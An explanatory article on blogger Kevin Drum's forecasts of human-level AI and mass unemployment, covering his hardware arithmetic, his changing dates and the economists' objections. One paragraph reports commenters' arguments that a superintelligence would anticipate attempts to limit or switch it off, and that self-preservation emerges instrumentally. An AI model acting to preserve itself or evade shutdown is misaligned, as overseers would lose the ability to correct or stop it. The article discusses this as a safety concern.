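# Kevin Drum's Jabberwocking and his predictions of human-level AI and mass unemployment

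## Kevin Drum and the blog Jabberwocking, 2021 to 2025

Kevin Drum (1958–2025) was one of the first American political bloggers to attract a large audience. He wrote about health care, inequality, crime, war and other news. For more than a decade he also argued that computers would match human intelligence within a few decades and that most people would then lose their jobs permanently. In 2021, after about thirteen years at the magazine Mother Jones, he started Jabberwocking, a personal blog that he kept up until days before his death on March 7, 2025.

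Human-level AI means AI able to do any mental task a person can do. Drum usually called it "true AI", and much of the industry calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all mental work. Moore's law is the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which multiplies the count by 32 in ten years and by roughly a thousand in twenty. Drum used the term loosely for the growth of computing power in general.

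Labor share, which belongs to the economic half of his case, is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines and software. If a country earns $100 and $60 goes to workers as pay and benefits, the labor share is 60 percent. The level depends on the measure, because economists disagree over details such as how to count the income of the self-employed. A falling labor share is one possible sign that machines are displacing workers, but it can have other causes.

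### From software marketing to blogging

Drum trained as a journalist but then worked outside journalism for twenty years. He left Caltech after two years for California State University, Long Beach, where he earned a journalism degree in 1981, during a recession. Paul Glastris, editor in chief of the Washington Monthly, wrote in the magazine's obituary (2025) that Drum then worked at a RadioShack store, which he ended up managing, before writing user manuals and rising through marketing jobs in the software industry. By the 1990s he was vice president of marketing at a software company in Irvine, California, according to Michael Neff's *The Different Drum Rules* (2006). Glastris thought the marketing work explained Drum's knack for short, accurate summaries of complicated material.

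He began blogging in his spare time in 2001 and soon had a following for his site Calpundit. In early 2004 Glastris was looking for a blogger and made an offer to Josh Marshall, who was building Talking Points Memo. Marshall declined and recommended Drum. Drum wrote the Monthly's blog, Political Animal, from 2004 to 2008, publishing about a dozen posts a day, and then moved to Mother Jones. In 2014 he learned that he had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Glastris connects Drum's 2021 move to an independent site with the chemotherapy and other treatments, which had become too much for him. Drum's last post on Jabberwocking went up three days before he died, as Marshall recalls in Talking Points Memo's *Remembering Kevin Drum*.

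### How the blog worked

Jabberwocking kept the form of Drum's earlier blogs but had no magazine or editor. In short posts, he would quote a passage from a newspaper or another blogger, then answer it with a chart or an argument.

Computing and Society's *A remembrance of Kevin Drum and his time-series charts*, by a teacher who uses Drum's posts in a research methods class, best explains how the charts worked. When an op-ed claimed, say, that housing had never been so unaffordable, Drum would plot the median house price and the median income over time, adjust both for inflation, and check whether the claim was true. One of his older posts challenged a newspaper report that listed the recession among the likely causes of the rise in the US suicide rate between 1999 and 2014. Drum split the figures for men from 2005 to 2014 into three periods. The rate rose most from 2005 to 2008, which he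 counted as before the recession, and least from 2011 to 2014, after years of hardship. If economic distress had been driving the increase, the rate should have risen least in the first period and most in the last.

This only checks an explanation, and Drum did not claim to have found the real cause. Computing and Society also acknowledges that a national average can hide very different conditions in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that Drum often did not say exactly where his data came from.

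Estimates of Drum's readership are rough. Gelfand, in *Kevin Drum, 1958-2025*, guessed that he had several tens of thousands of readers, maybe more. Four of the AI posts discussed below drew 52, 59, 71 and 82 comments. Clay Risen's New York Times obituary, quoted at length in the political scientist Daniel Drezner's *Kevin Drum, R.I.P*, credits Drum with a civil and respectful tone. His readers were less civil about AI. They called Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, a grifter and the economist Alex Tabarrok an idiot. A large share of them also thought Drum was plainly wrong.

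### What he wrote about AI

In March 2023, in the Jabberwocking post *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us*, Drum called ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released in late 2022, "absolutely remarkable." He wrote that it could produce high-school-level text on nearly any subject and would likely reach college level and then PhD level in a few more years, though it was weak at arithmetic. He was exasperated by commentators who found it underwhelming, and in particular by a new essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors. They argued that such programs differ profoundly from human minds and have defects that nobody can remove, the worst being that the programs can describe and predict but cannot explain.

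Drum argued that if a crude text predictor can write essays much like ours, we should think less of whatever produces ours. In his view, people rely largely on pattern matching and unreliable induction, rarely come up with anything original, and often have no idea why they do what they do. He also saw no reason to think explanation was impossible for every model of this general kind. A machine might think well without thinking the way people do, he reasoned, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings.

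It is a decent argument against Chomsky's "never" but a weaker one for "soon", because two processes can produce similar essays and still differ greatly in what else they can do. Some readers challenged the argument. One said that language models cannot be learning as people do, because they train on far more text than any human will ever read. Drum's airplane analogy already answers that. Another compared training to averaging a noisy measurement, where each further gain in clarity takes about twice as many readings as the last. On this view, chatbots would soon run out of text and stop improving. The analogy does not answer this objection, which concerns the supply of data, a subject Drum's post does not discuss.

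Drum did not mention trying ChatGPT in that post, but some of his readers reported results. A mathematician said a colleague had asked for an essay on a tiny research field and got one about a better-known field, with references to publications that did not exist. A reader who worked in elemental analysis got fluent text with several severe errors. Another reader thought Amazon's Alexa was more advanced because it tells users when it has no answer.

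Drum knew that AI models made errors. In January 2025 a commenter reminded him that he had posted about their inaccuracy only days earlier. But he did not think these errors were much evidence about the future. Around the spring of 2024, in Jabberwocking's *AI is going to replace low-wage workers*, he wrote that the limitations of current models were inevitable and "won't last long", and that dwelling on what AI could do then was "badly misguided". This is a reasonable position about a technology that is improving quickly, but it also makes the forecast hard to refute, because no failure of a current model could count against it.

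Drum took a similar view of self-driving cars. In August 2023 California regulators voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In a Jabberwocking post on the vote, Drum argued that driverless cars were therefore already "really" here. He wrote that highways were easier than city streets, so only parking lots, drive-throughs, dirt roads and the like remained. He stood by his "longtime prediction of 2025" for the finished technology.

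One reader searched the archive and found that in November 2018 Drum had brought his date forward from 2025 to 2022 for driverless cars that ordinary customers could buy or lease. Other readers brought up snow, unmarked roads and the engineer's rule that the last tenth of a project takes as long as everything before it. One checked the safety record with the sort of arithmetic Drum liked to apply to other people's claims. The national death rate was 1.35 per 100 million miles, and by this reader's count the two companies had driven about 2 million miles without a driver. Human drivers would have caused about 0.027 deaths over that distance, so a record of zero deaths was next to no evidence that the cars were safe.

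### Jobs before safety

When Drum wrote about AI, though, he mostly wrote about its effect on work. In the July 2023 Jabberwocking post *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, he wrote that true AI had "no plausible endpoint except mass unemployment" unless artificial measures prevented it. In the low-wage post of 2024, he put the first wave of workers to be replaced in the United States at 3 million cashiers, 2 million truck drivers and 1 million people in grounds maintenance. He wrote that replacement in large numbers was "still a few years away" and that bloggers and university professors would be replaced too.

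Drum's ranking of the dangers is clearest in *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*, a Jabberwocking post from January 2025, two months before he died. Drum quoted a passage in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was starting to aim past human-level AI at superintelligence, and that there was a need to act with great care. For Drum, the need for care was economic. He foresaw "massive, permanent unemployment", then probably a populist rebellion, because the rich were not ready for the enormous transfer of wealth that would have to follow. He thought everyone would eventually accept the transfer. He expected superintelligence in 2033.

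AI safety researchers worry instead that a system more capable than its makers could pursue goals they did not intend and resist correction, with human extinction as the worst case. Drum's post left this out, but his readers raised it in the comments. One wrote that a superintelligence would quickly think of every way people might try to limit it or switch it off, so that mass unemployment would be "just the starting point". Another, replying to a similar worry, said that software has no will to live unless someone programs one in. A third answered with the standard argument from the safety literature. A machine with almost any goal, even routing data or making paperclips, can work out that it is more likely to reach the goal if it continues to exist, so self-preservation can emerge without anyone programming it in.

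The ChatGPT post also suggests that Drum was not very worried about extinction. It ends with him asking whether we can build something better than the human brain and replying that he "sure as hell" hopes so, which someone who feared extinction would be unlikely to write. He does not discuss extinction, a pause in AI development or copyright in that post or in the ones on driverless taxis, low-wage work and Altman. (A reader who worked at an AI company did raise copyright in a comment on the low-wage post, predicting that lawsuits would put a stop to the way these models are trained.) Four posts from four years of steady blogging cannot establish that he never wrote about these subjects. Still, one of the four was about superintelligence, and he would probably have mentioned loss of control there if it had worried him much.

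### How other bloggers judged his method

Writers who paid tribute to Drum after his death consistently praised his careful judgment and use of evidence. Marshall admired his "restraint and his caution" in a trade that rewards hyperbole, and wrote that when Drum disagreed with you, it was time to re-check your work. John Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called his approach to policy ruthlessly driven by data and evidence. Freethought Blogs' *Kevin Drum (1958-2025)* (2025) described his politics as too centrist but expressed respect for his fact-checking. Glastris considered him proof that "level-headed, non-alarmist" commentary could find an audience.

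Drum had critics while he was alive, though obituaries tend to be kind. In 2017 a researcher named Piston complained that Drum had badly misdescribed Piston's work on public attitudes to homeless people in a post. Drum's best-known essay, a 2013 piece in Mother Jones, argued that lead from car exhaust explained the rise and fall of violent crime in America. The writer Jim Manzi criticized it within weeks. Marshall had doubts about any theory that attributes so much to a single cause, but took this one seriously because Drum was convinced.

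I think the record suggests that that trust should not carry over very far to AI, because Drum lacked the kind of data he usually relied on. He had decades of figures on lead and crime to compare, but there was no data yet on mass unemployment caused by AI, and the figures that did exist favored his critics. One reader of the low-wage post asked why AI was spreading during one of the strongest job markets in American history, and when the first signs of the crash would arrive. Drum usually answered alarming claims by showing that things had looked much the same for years, but when readers made that argument to him about AI, he rejected it. Another reader joked that Drum worried more than a normal person about only two things, AI taking all the jobs and cancer, and that he seemed "pretty blithe" about cancer.

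Drum's peers hardly mentioned his AI forecasts in their tributes. Glastris, Marshall, Drezner and Michael Tomasky do not mention AI at all. Tomasky's tribute in the New Republic, *In Honor of Kevin Drum*, recalls Drum's anger over the Iraq War and inequality and then turns to photographs of cats. Gruber mentions AI once, in a list of what Drum had covered in his final week: Ukraine, tariffs, the budget, and an AI-generated "bias meter" at the Los Angeles Times.

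## How Drum derived a date for human-level AI

Drum based his date for human-level AI on a calculation about hardware. He treated the human brain as a machine that performs a certain number of calculations per second, estimated when an ordinary computer would match it, and allowed some extra years for the software. He arrived at 2040, and first set out the argument in a Mother Jones essay, *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?* (2013).

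Other forecasters used this method before him. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the processing power and memory needed to match a brain's abilities, extended past trends, and expected cheap machines of that capacity in the 2020s. About half of the forecasts in AI Impacts' *How AI timelines are estimated* are based on hardware in a similar way. The forecaster estimates how much computation the brain does, projects the falling price of computing to find the year when that much computation becomes cheap, and then guesses how much longer the software will take.

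### Filling Lake Michigan

In 2013 computers were far below human ability, and Drum had to explain how they could reach it in 27 years. He borrowed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's story of a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board holds about four billion grains, and the last square alone holds about nine billion billion.

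Drum replaced the chessboard with Lake Michigan. Suppose the lake is empty in 1940 and you add one fluid ounce of water. Every eighteen months after that, you add twice as much as the time before. Drum wrote that he started in 1940 because the first programmable computer dates from about then. He used eighteen months as the doubling time for Moore's law, and he picked Lake Michigan because its volume in fluid ounces is roughly the number of calculations a brain performs per second.

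The lake holds about 4,900 cubic kilometers, or 1.7 × 10^17 fluid ounces. Doubling one ounce 57 times gives 1.4 × 10^17 ounces, which is enough to fill the lake when added to the water from earlier years. Fifty-seven doublings at 18 months each take 85.5 years, so the lake is full in mid-2025.

The lake looks empty for most of that time because each addition is slightly larger than all the earlier ones put together. In 2010, ten doublings before the end, it holds only about a thousandth of its volume, enough to cover the bed to a depth of about three inches. This agrees with Drum's own milestones of a gallon in 1950, a swimming pool in 1970, "a few inches of water here and there" in 2010 and about 40 feet in 2020. *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes them at length.

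Drum used the lake to answer people who found the AI of 2013 unimpressive. In *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, a Mother Jones blog post about the essay, he admitted that examples such as driverless cars and Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer, seemed like "pretty weak tea". But he argued that weak examples were what one should expect shortly before the end, so they showed how close AI was. That conclusion goes too far, because someone standing on the lake bed in 2010 would see the same few inches of water whether the full lake was 280 feet deep or 280,000. The analogy shows that AI could be close despite slow visible progress, but concluding that it is close requires the numbers.

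### Brain estimates and doubling times

Wood (2013) reports in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan* that Drum estimated the brain's computing power at about 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion calculations per second, and expected the average computer to match it by 2025. The comparison in the title is loose, since the lake holds about 17 times that many ounces. A machine that performed one calculation per second in 1940 and doubled its speed every 18 months would reach 10 petaflops around 2020.

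Nobody knows how much computing power the brain has. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* put it at 100 trillion instructions per second, or about 0.1 petaflop. Scientific American's *Computers have a lot to learn from the human brain, engineers say* reported an estimate of more than 38 petaflops from the IBM researcher Modha. TechRadar's *Could technology make your brain redundant* reported a consensus of at least 100 petaflops, with some estimates as high as 1,000. The sources also disagreed on whether existing machines had passed the brain. Scientific American's *Computers versus Brains* rated Fujitsu's K supercomputer four times faster than a brain, while TechRadar considered the brain much more powerful than the K.

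Drum's date is not very sensitive to this uncertainty, because a tenfold change in the brain estimate is only 3.3 doublings, or five years. The hardware would arrive ten years later than he thought if matching the brain takes 1,000 petaflops, a hundred times his figure, and ten years earlier if 0.1 petaflop is enough.

The doubling time matters much more. Drum uses 18 months, which *Keeping Up with Moore's Law* gives as the figure for overall processor performance, which benefits from both faster transistors and more of them. With a doubling time of 24 months, the pace for transistor counts alone, the lake does not fill until 2054.

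Drum's own summary of computer history also implies slower growth. In a passage that appears in The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013), he wrote that computers had gone from a trillionth of a brain's power to a thousandth, still not much more than a hamster's. That billionfold increase is 30 doublings, or about one every two and a half years from 1940 to 2013. At that rate, the remaining thousandfold increase would take until about 2037. This calculation is a little unfair to Drum, because he was comparing room-sized early computers with much cheaper machines, and growth per dollar was faster.

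Chips also seemed to be improving more slowly. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) dates the slowdown to about 2005, when gains in clock speed and performance flattened and manufacturers began putting several processor cores on one chip. Intel had trouble with one new generation of chips and then postponed the next.

Drum replied to this objection in a second long essay for Mother Jones (2017). He wrote that designers would build specialized chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, which Google said was up to 30 times faster than an Intel processor at machine learning. Computers could also run many processors in parallel, much as the brain runs about 100 billion neurons. The fastest computer of 2017 had more than 10 million cores. He concluded that total computing power would almost certainly keep growing for many years even if Moore's law stopped.

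That is a good answer to anyone who thinks progress will stop, but it does not show that a particular date will hold. A 30-fold gain equals about seven years of doubling every 18 months, and designers cannot repeat the switch from general to specialized chips every few years. Doubling the number of processors also roughly doubles the cost, and Drum's forecast required brain-scale computing to become cheap.

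Drum had better evidence a year later. In *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (Mother Jones, 2018), he used a Wikipedia table to estimate what 30 petaflops would cost. He found that the price of computing had fallen about sevenfold in four years, or by half every 17 months, which was very close to his original assumption. He told readers not to take the estimate too seriously, because he had multiplied the price of the cheapest chips by several hundred and left out the power supplies, cooling and circuitry that a real machine needs.

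### Fifteen years for the software

Drum recognized that hardware alone would not produce human-level AI. "Raw speed isn't everything", he wrote in a line of the 2013 essay that ConservativeHome quoted. Marketplace's *Why we could all be replaced by robots in the near future* (2013) mistakenly gave 2025, his date for the hardware, as the year when robots would take all our jobs. Drum expected machines as smart as people to arrive 15 years after the hardware, although he thought mass unemployment would begin well before then, around 2030.

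Those 15 years are a guess about how fast programmers will work, since the doubling calculation only concerns hardware. AI Impacts also describes this step of the method as a guess. In his post about the essay, Drum asked himself whether he had proved his case and answered, "Not by a mile." He had meant the piece mainly as a provocation.

Critics of this kind of forecast concentrate on the software. A writer for Scroll.in imagined a dog with a sped-up brain, which would think about squirrels more quickly but still would not play chess or write a sonnet. The roboticist Brooks pointed to OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm C. elegans from the bottom up, which by its own account was not yet halfway there. The worm has a few hundred neurons, so a shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain the slow progress. But Brooks was arguing with people who hope to upload their minds into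 computers, while Drum's forecast required a program that could do the same work as a brain, which may be easier or harder than copying one.

Much seems to depend on this guess. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* set the required computing power at only a hundredth of Drum's figure, yet predicted that machines would begin to rival human intelligence in 2050, a decade after his date.

Drum's best argument about software is in the 2018 post, where he called software "almost certainly the gating item". At the time, only one or two hundred researchers with gigantic budgets could use a computer as powerful as a brain. He expected software research to take off once tens of thousands could. Moravec had similarly argued that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster machines. This is a good reason to expect software to follow hardware, but it doesn't establish how many years behind software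 will be.

Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, responded to Drum within days in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). He noted that writers at Forbes and The Economist roughly agreed with Drum's date of 2040. A LessWrong reader had expected the article to promote MIRI's own work and was surprised to find a careful guide to forecasting AI.

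Muehlhauser preferred a range to a single year. When he later reviewed surveys of expert opinion for Open Philanthropy, he thought only one avoided certain basic problems, a 2014 survey of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2024, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070, but individual answers differed widely. Drum's date of 2040 was earlier than the median respondent's 50 percent date but well within the range of expert opinion.

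### The 2017 version

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Coming Whether You Like It Or Not* (Mother Jones, 2017), Drum called the question of whether AI was coming soon "too boring to spend much time on". He wrote that the speed of its arrival depended solely on fundamentals, mostly the falling cost of parallel computing, and on interest in AI software.

The long essay later that year nevertheless contains a new timetable. Drum now estimated the brain's computing power at 10 to 50 petaflops. He expected visible progress toward AI around 2025, a tenth of a brain's power a decade later, and human-level AI a decade after that. In *Will a Robot Take your Job?*, Diana (2017) took the last two dates to be 2035 and 2045.

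This timetable does not fit the growth rate Drum gave in the same essay. He wrote that computing power doubles every couple of years, but a tenfold increase in ten years means doubling about every three. A computer with a tenth of a brain's power in 2035 would match the brain by the end of 2041 if computing power doubled every two years, or in 2040 if it doubled every 18 months.

It is odd that Drum expected a computer with a tenth of a human brain's power in 2035, because he also wrote that the fastest computer of 2017 already had about as much power as a whole brain. He was probably thinking of machines at very different prices. The 2017 computer cost more than $100 million, and he expected the same power to cost less than $1 million in ten years, which means the price would halve every 18 months. If prices kept falling at that rate after 2027, a brain's worth of computing would cost about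 $25,000 in 2035, and a tenth of that would cost about $2,500, the price of a good desktop computer.

On this reading the 2035 figure makes sense, but the desktop would match a brain in 2040, five years before Drum's date for human-level AI. Perhaps he meant the extra years for software. If so, he had become much more optimistic about how quickly it could be written. In 2013 he expected an ordinary computer to match the brain in 2025 and allowed 15 more years for the software. Four years later the hardware date had slipped by about 15 years and the AI date by only five, a change Drum did not mention.

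Drum addressed the objection that people had been predicting AI for decades and it never came. He replied that the early optimists had not realized how little computing power they had. Even the fastest mainframes of the 1970s, he said, had about a billionth of the processing power of a brain, and once researchers understood this, the field became "almost painfully realistic". His point about computing power is a fair explanation of the early failures if hardware was what held AI back. But he was too generous in calling the field realistic, because in 2009 Modha had predicted that computers would be able to simulate the workings of the human brain by 2018.

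### The survey of machine-learning researchers

In 2017, Drum relied on his own arithmetic and also cited a survey of machine-learning researchers by a team from Oxford and Yale. The survey covered 32 specific milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The team asked in several ways when AI would reach each one. Researchers could name the years by which they saw a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of success, or give the chance of success by 2026 and by 2036.

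Drum reported the survey's result for all human tasks as a plain prediction that AI would be able to do any of them by 2060. But the researchers saw only a 50 percent chance of this by the survey's date, which *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists as 2061. That was some 15 years later than Drum's own date, so the survey supported his general view that human-level AI was decades rather than centuries away, but not his date of 2045. Drum added that, according to the researchers, it might take another century before literally everyone was out of work, which he found "hardly any solace".

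The next few surveys gave similar answers. The same list gives the year by which human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of arriving as 2068 in a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues and 2060 in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* reports a much earlier median of 2047 from a later survey of experts, with a 10 percent chance by 2027.

Forecasts based on the brain also moved earlier. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a more elaborate version of Drum's method. It estimates what it would cost to train a model as big as a brain to do the hardest human tasks, and when someone could afford to. According to Cold Takes' *Where AI forecasting stands today*, this approach gives about a 50 percent chance of AI that would transform the world by 2055. In 2020, Cotra's own 50 percent date was 2050. By 2022 it was 2040, which made Drum's original date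 look fairly ordinary.

### From 2045 to 2033

Drum's dates did not move steadily in one direction. In Mother Jones' *Robots*, an undated post probably from 2017, he expected the first glimmers of true AI in about ten years and full AI 20 or 30 years after that, which would be between 2047 and 2057. In a footnote, he listed opposing arguments he respected: Moore's law might be breaking down, robots might never become sociable, and we might be underestimating what it takes to emulate a brain we barely understand. He thought all had weaknesses, "but they aren't ridiculous". In July 2018 he expected affordable brain-scale computers in another decade or so and true AI in two or three decades.

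| Written | Brain-scale hardware | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Average computer by 2025 | 2040 |
| 2017 essay | Over $100 million in 2017, under $1 million by about 2027 | About 2045 |
| Undated, probably 2017 | No date | About 2047 to 2057 |
| July 2018 | Affordable for most AI researchers by about 2028 | About 2038 to 2048 |
| January 2025 | No date | Superintelligence in 2033 |

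The last row shows a much bigger change than the others. If Drum expected superintelligence in 2033, he must have expected human-level AI by then, five years before the earliest date he had suggested in 2018. In the January 2025 post on Jabberwocking he wrote that he would "stick with" 2033, so he had apparently settled on it earlier. He gave no reason for the date in that post, and one commenter asked how he had pulled it out of the ether.

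ChatGPT is the most likely reason. By 2023 Drum was judging AI by what it could write. If that is where 2033 came from, he had largely stopped counting petaflops and was extrapolating from the models' performance. He may also have looked at other people's forecasts. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* lists estimates of 2033 from Metaculus and 2032 from Manifold, both forecasting sites, but Drum's post mentions neither.

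## Why Drum expected AI to end most paid work

Drum's date for human-level AI moved by decades, but from 2013 on he hardly changed his account of what would happen to jobs. He put it most briefly in the July 2023 Jabberwocking post about the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed power looms in the early nineteenth century. The argument has four steps:

1. The Industrial Revolution mostly replaced muscle power, so people still had work that needed brains, including the work of running the new machines.
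2. Human-level AI can, by definition, do anything a human brain can do.
3. AI can therefore also do any new job that AI creates, and do it better and more cheaply than a person.
4. Employers will have almost no reason to hire people, and most people will be out of work for good.

In his 2017 Mother Jones essay, Drum argued that workers displaced by AI could not move into jobs tending the machines, as people did after the power loom, because intelligent robots would build, program, repair and manage themselves.

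One reader of the 2023 post complained that Drum was begging the question, since if you assume a tool that does everything better than people, nothing remains that people do better. The complaint is partly fair, because much of the argument follows from a definition. In a follow-up to his essay, Drum (2017) named two "soft points" for critics to attack, his claim that usable AI would arrive fairly soon and his claim that no jobs would remain in which people were better. He thought the second would be much harder to refute, but most of the economists' objections concern it.

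### A sample of one

In the 2023 post, Drum replied to the financier Steven Rattner, who had argued from history that higher productivity brings higher wages and cheaper goods, so people buy more, firms produce more, and new jobs appear. Drum wrote that there had been only one genuine Industrial Revolution, and that a sample of one cannot predict how every later revolution will turn out.

Whether the sample size is one depends on how you count. A reader pointed out that Drum was treating everything from James Watt's steam engine to the internet as a single event. Another, commenting on the Jabberwocking post about low-wage workers, brought up farming, where machines replaced more than 90 percent of the workers without leaving half the country unemployed. Software had also already taken over a good deal of bookkeeping and payroll calculation, and the clerks' successors found other jobs. Drum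 could object that tractors replace only muscle, but the clerks' work was brain work.

The reader who brought up farming also asked, under the 2023 post, how Drum could know the outcome if AI was so new that history was no guide. Drum would have answered that he was reasoning from the definition of human-level AI. That reasoning works for the time when machines can do everything, but Drum expected huge job losses well before then.

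In 2017 Drum sorted jobs the way economists do, into physical and cognitive, routine and nonroutine. Routine work, such as truck driving or accounts payable, follows set procedures, while nonroutine work, such as home health care or teaching, does not. He expected all routine jobs, nearly half of the US labor force, to disappear by the mid-2030s, about a decade before he then expected human-level AI. The definition of human-level AI can't explain mass unemployment during that decade, because machines would still be unable to do some things that people can, and displaced workers could move into those jobs as the farmers did. Drum needed a separate argument that the jobs would vanish faster than people could move, and he offered only the speed of the last few doublings in computing power.

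### Better does not mean cheaper

The definition of human-level AI also covers only what a machine can do, not what it costs, so "more cheaply" in step 3 is a separate premise.

Drum defended it in 2017 by noting that robots can work 168 hours a week. That equals the hours of 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. If each of them earns $35,000 a year, a reader's figure for a janitor, the robot is worth up to $147,000 a year to an employer who has work for it around the clock. Another reader expected robot makers to charge far more, perhaps $500,000 a year for a machine that does the work of ten people at $15 an hour. Those ten people cost about $312,000 a year, so an employer would keep them at that price.

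Both prices are made up, and either could turn out to be the lower one. Decades of falling computer prices supported Drum's prediction. But a robot janitor also needs hands, motors and batteries, and Drum said little about these because by "robots" he mainly meant intelligence.

### Comparative advantage

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objected that people could still have well-paid work even if AI might become better than them at everything. He based this on comparative advantage, the principle that hiring a worse worker can be profitable if the better one's limited time is worth more elsewhere.

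Suppose an AI system can either design circuits worth $500 an hour or write ten business letters an hour. A person can write two letters an hour and is very bad at designing circuits. Customers pay $20 a letter. The system's owner would make $200 an hour from letters but $500 from circuits, so the owner keeps it on circuits. The person writes the letters and can earn up to $40 an hour, even though the AI system writes them five times as fast.

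The person has this job only because machine time is expensive. Suppose companies build more machines than circuit design can use. The spare machines have no more valuable use than writing letters, so an hour of their time costs only the electricity and upkeep, say $5. A machine writes ten letters in that hour, so competition pushes the price down to 50 cents each, and the person, who writes two an hour, earns $1 an hour.

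The person still has a comparative advantage in letters, but nobody can live on $1 an hour. In general, if a machine works *k* times as fast as a person and an hour of machine time costs *r*, no employer will pay the person more than *r*/*k* an hour for the same work. Faster machines and cheaper machine time lower that ceiling, while more valuable uses for the machines raise it.

Smith thinks no amount of abundance can remove the protection, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best, so machine time always has a valuable alternative use. This may well keep *r* above zero, but it does not keep *r*/*k* above the cost of food and rent.

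Smith partly concedes this. He notes that horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land and human care they needed became worth more in other uses. AI and people both need energy, and the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford to eat. People are safe only if something limits AI without limiting them, such as a shortage of chips. Smith considers this plausible because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called plentiful jobs possible rather than certain, and he favored legal limits on the land and energy that data centers use.

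Drum replied to Smith on Jabberwocking in March 2024. He agreed that if hostile aliens invaded, people would grow their own food to free every robot for the war. But he expected AI to need only a tiny fraction of the world's computing power to do all human work. Without an emergency like that, he found it "vanishingly unlikely" that society would choose drudgery for everyone to free the last 0.01 percent of that power.

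Drum conceded his best point when he allowed that the abundance of computing power "technically" does not matter, because that abundance is what cuts the letter writer's wage to $1. The political point he preferred is weaker, since nobody votes on whether a firm hires a letter writer, and a person with no other income will take the job. People can turn down drudgery only if someone else pays their bills, and then they are at leisure, a much better fate than Drum predicted.

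The economist Adam Ozimek suggested that if AI is better than people at everything, it will also be better at teaching them. Drum answered that the finest education will not turn a dullard into Einstein. The wage ceiling supports Drum, because a tutor who doubles the letter writer's speed raises the wage only from $1 to $2.

Drum's prediction holds in an economic model by Daniel Susskind of Oxford, in which a new type of capital purely displaces labor and wages fall to zero. Fortune (2019) described the model but reported that virtually no other researcher would go that far. The disagreement has lasted. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, people who build AI expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, but people who study labor markets do not.

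### Weak links and human contact

In his August 2017 post for Mother Jones, Drum conceded that legislators, chief executives and a few artists might keep their jobs. He called such exceptions nitpicking, because there would still be mass unemployment even if 20 percent of jobs survived.

That assumes the surviving kinds of work would not grow. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a reason to think they might. In their model, tasks are complements, meaning that a lot of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the slowest task limits total output. Suppose a product needs two equally important tasks in amounts *a* and *b*, and output is 2/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), a simple case of their formula. When both amounts are 1, output is 1. If machines raise *a* to 1,000 while *b*, which people still supply, stays at 1, output does not quite reach 2. The human task is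 now scarce, and most of the money goes to whoever can do it.

Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. In the first, machines eventually do every task, and capital's share of income rises to 100 percent. In the second, a small set of tasks always needs people, and labor's share rises to 100 percent. In the third, the shares settle in between. Output per person is much the same in all three for 75 years. In the baseline simulation, it is only 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers are very preliminary, partly because they estimated the extent of past automation by asking ChatGPT.

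This is a strong answer to Drum's remark about leftover jobs. It is weaker against his main argument, in which no tasks are left for people. Even if labor's share of income stayed high, a former truck driver might not be able to do the remaining work.

The tasks most likely to stay human are those where the customer wants a person. Readers of the 2023 post suggested care for children, the old and the sick, as well as live theater and sports. Drum did not "buy this for a second." He wrote that people practically beg to be fooled in their relationships, and that in 20 or 30 years robots might be more loved than other humans. He may be right about company and comfort, where a convincing imitation could give customers the feeling they are paying for. His argument seems weaker for sports, because people go to footraces to watch humans run even though they know a motorcycle is faster.

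### Signs of automation after 2000

Drum also thought machines had already begun displacing workers. His 2013 essay listed five trends to expect if they had: a smaller share of the population in work, fewer job openings, flat middle-class incomes, companies hoarding cash instead of investing it, and a smaller share of national income going to workers. He found all five in the US figures from about 2000 onward. He wrote that labor's share of income had held steady at around 70 percent until then.

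Drum admitted that this established little. In the companion post for Mother Jones, he described automation's effect so far as only "a tiny amount", too little to demonstrate conclusively. Each trend might have another cause, and he acknowledged that an aging population and the financial crisis explained some of the decline. But he thought automation was the simplest explanation for all the trends together.

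There were other explanations for the fall in labor's share of income. The LessWrong post *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* objected that the graph Drum linked to seemed to show the share falling since about 1970, which would make 2000 a poor starting point. Chicago Booth reported a finding by Simcha Barkai, then a doctoral student, that the share of output spent on capital, including robots and software, was falling too. If robots were the cause, spending on them should have gone up. Barkai thought the money was going to profits instead. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, blamed deliberate policy choices about globalization, collective bargaining and labor standards. Drum's fourth trend, low investment, also fits poorly with automation, because a company that replaces its workers with machines has to buy the machines. Drum attributed the low investment to weak consumer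 spending.

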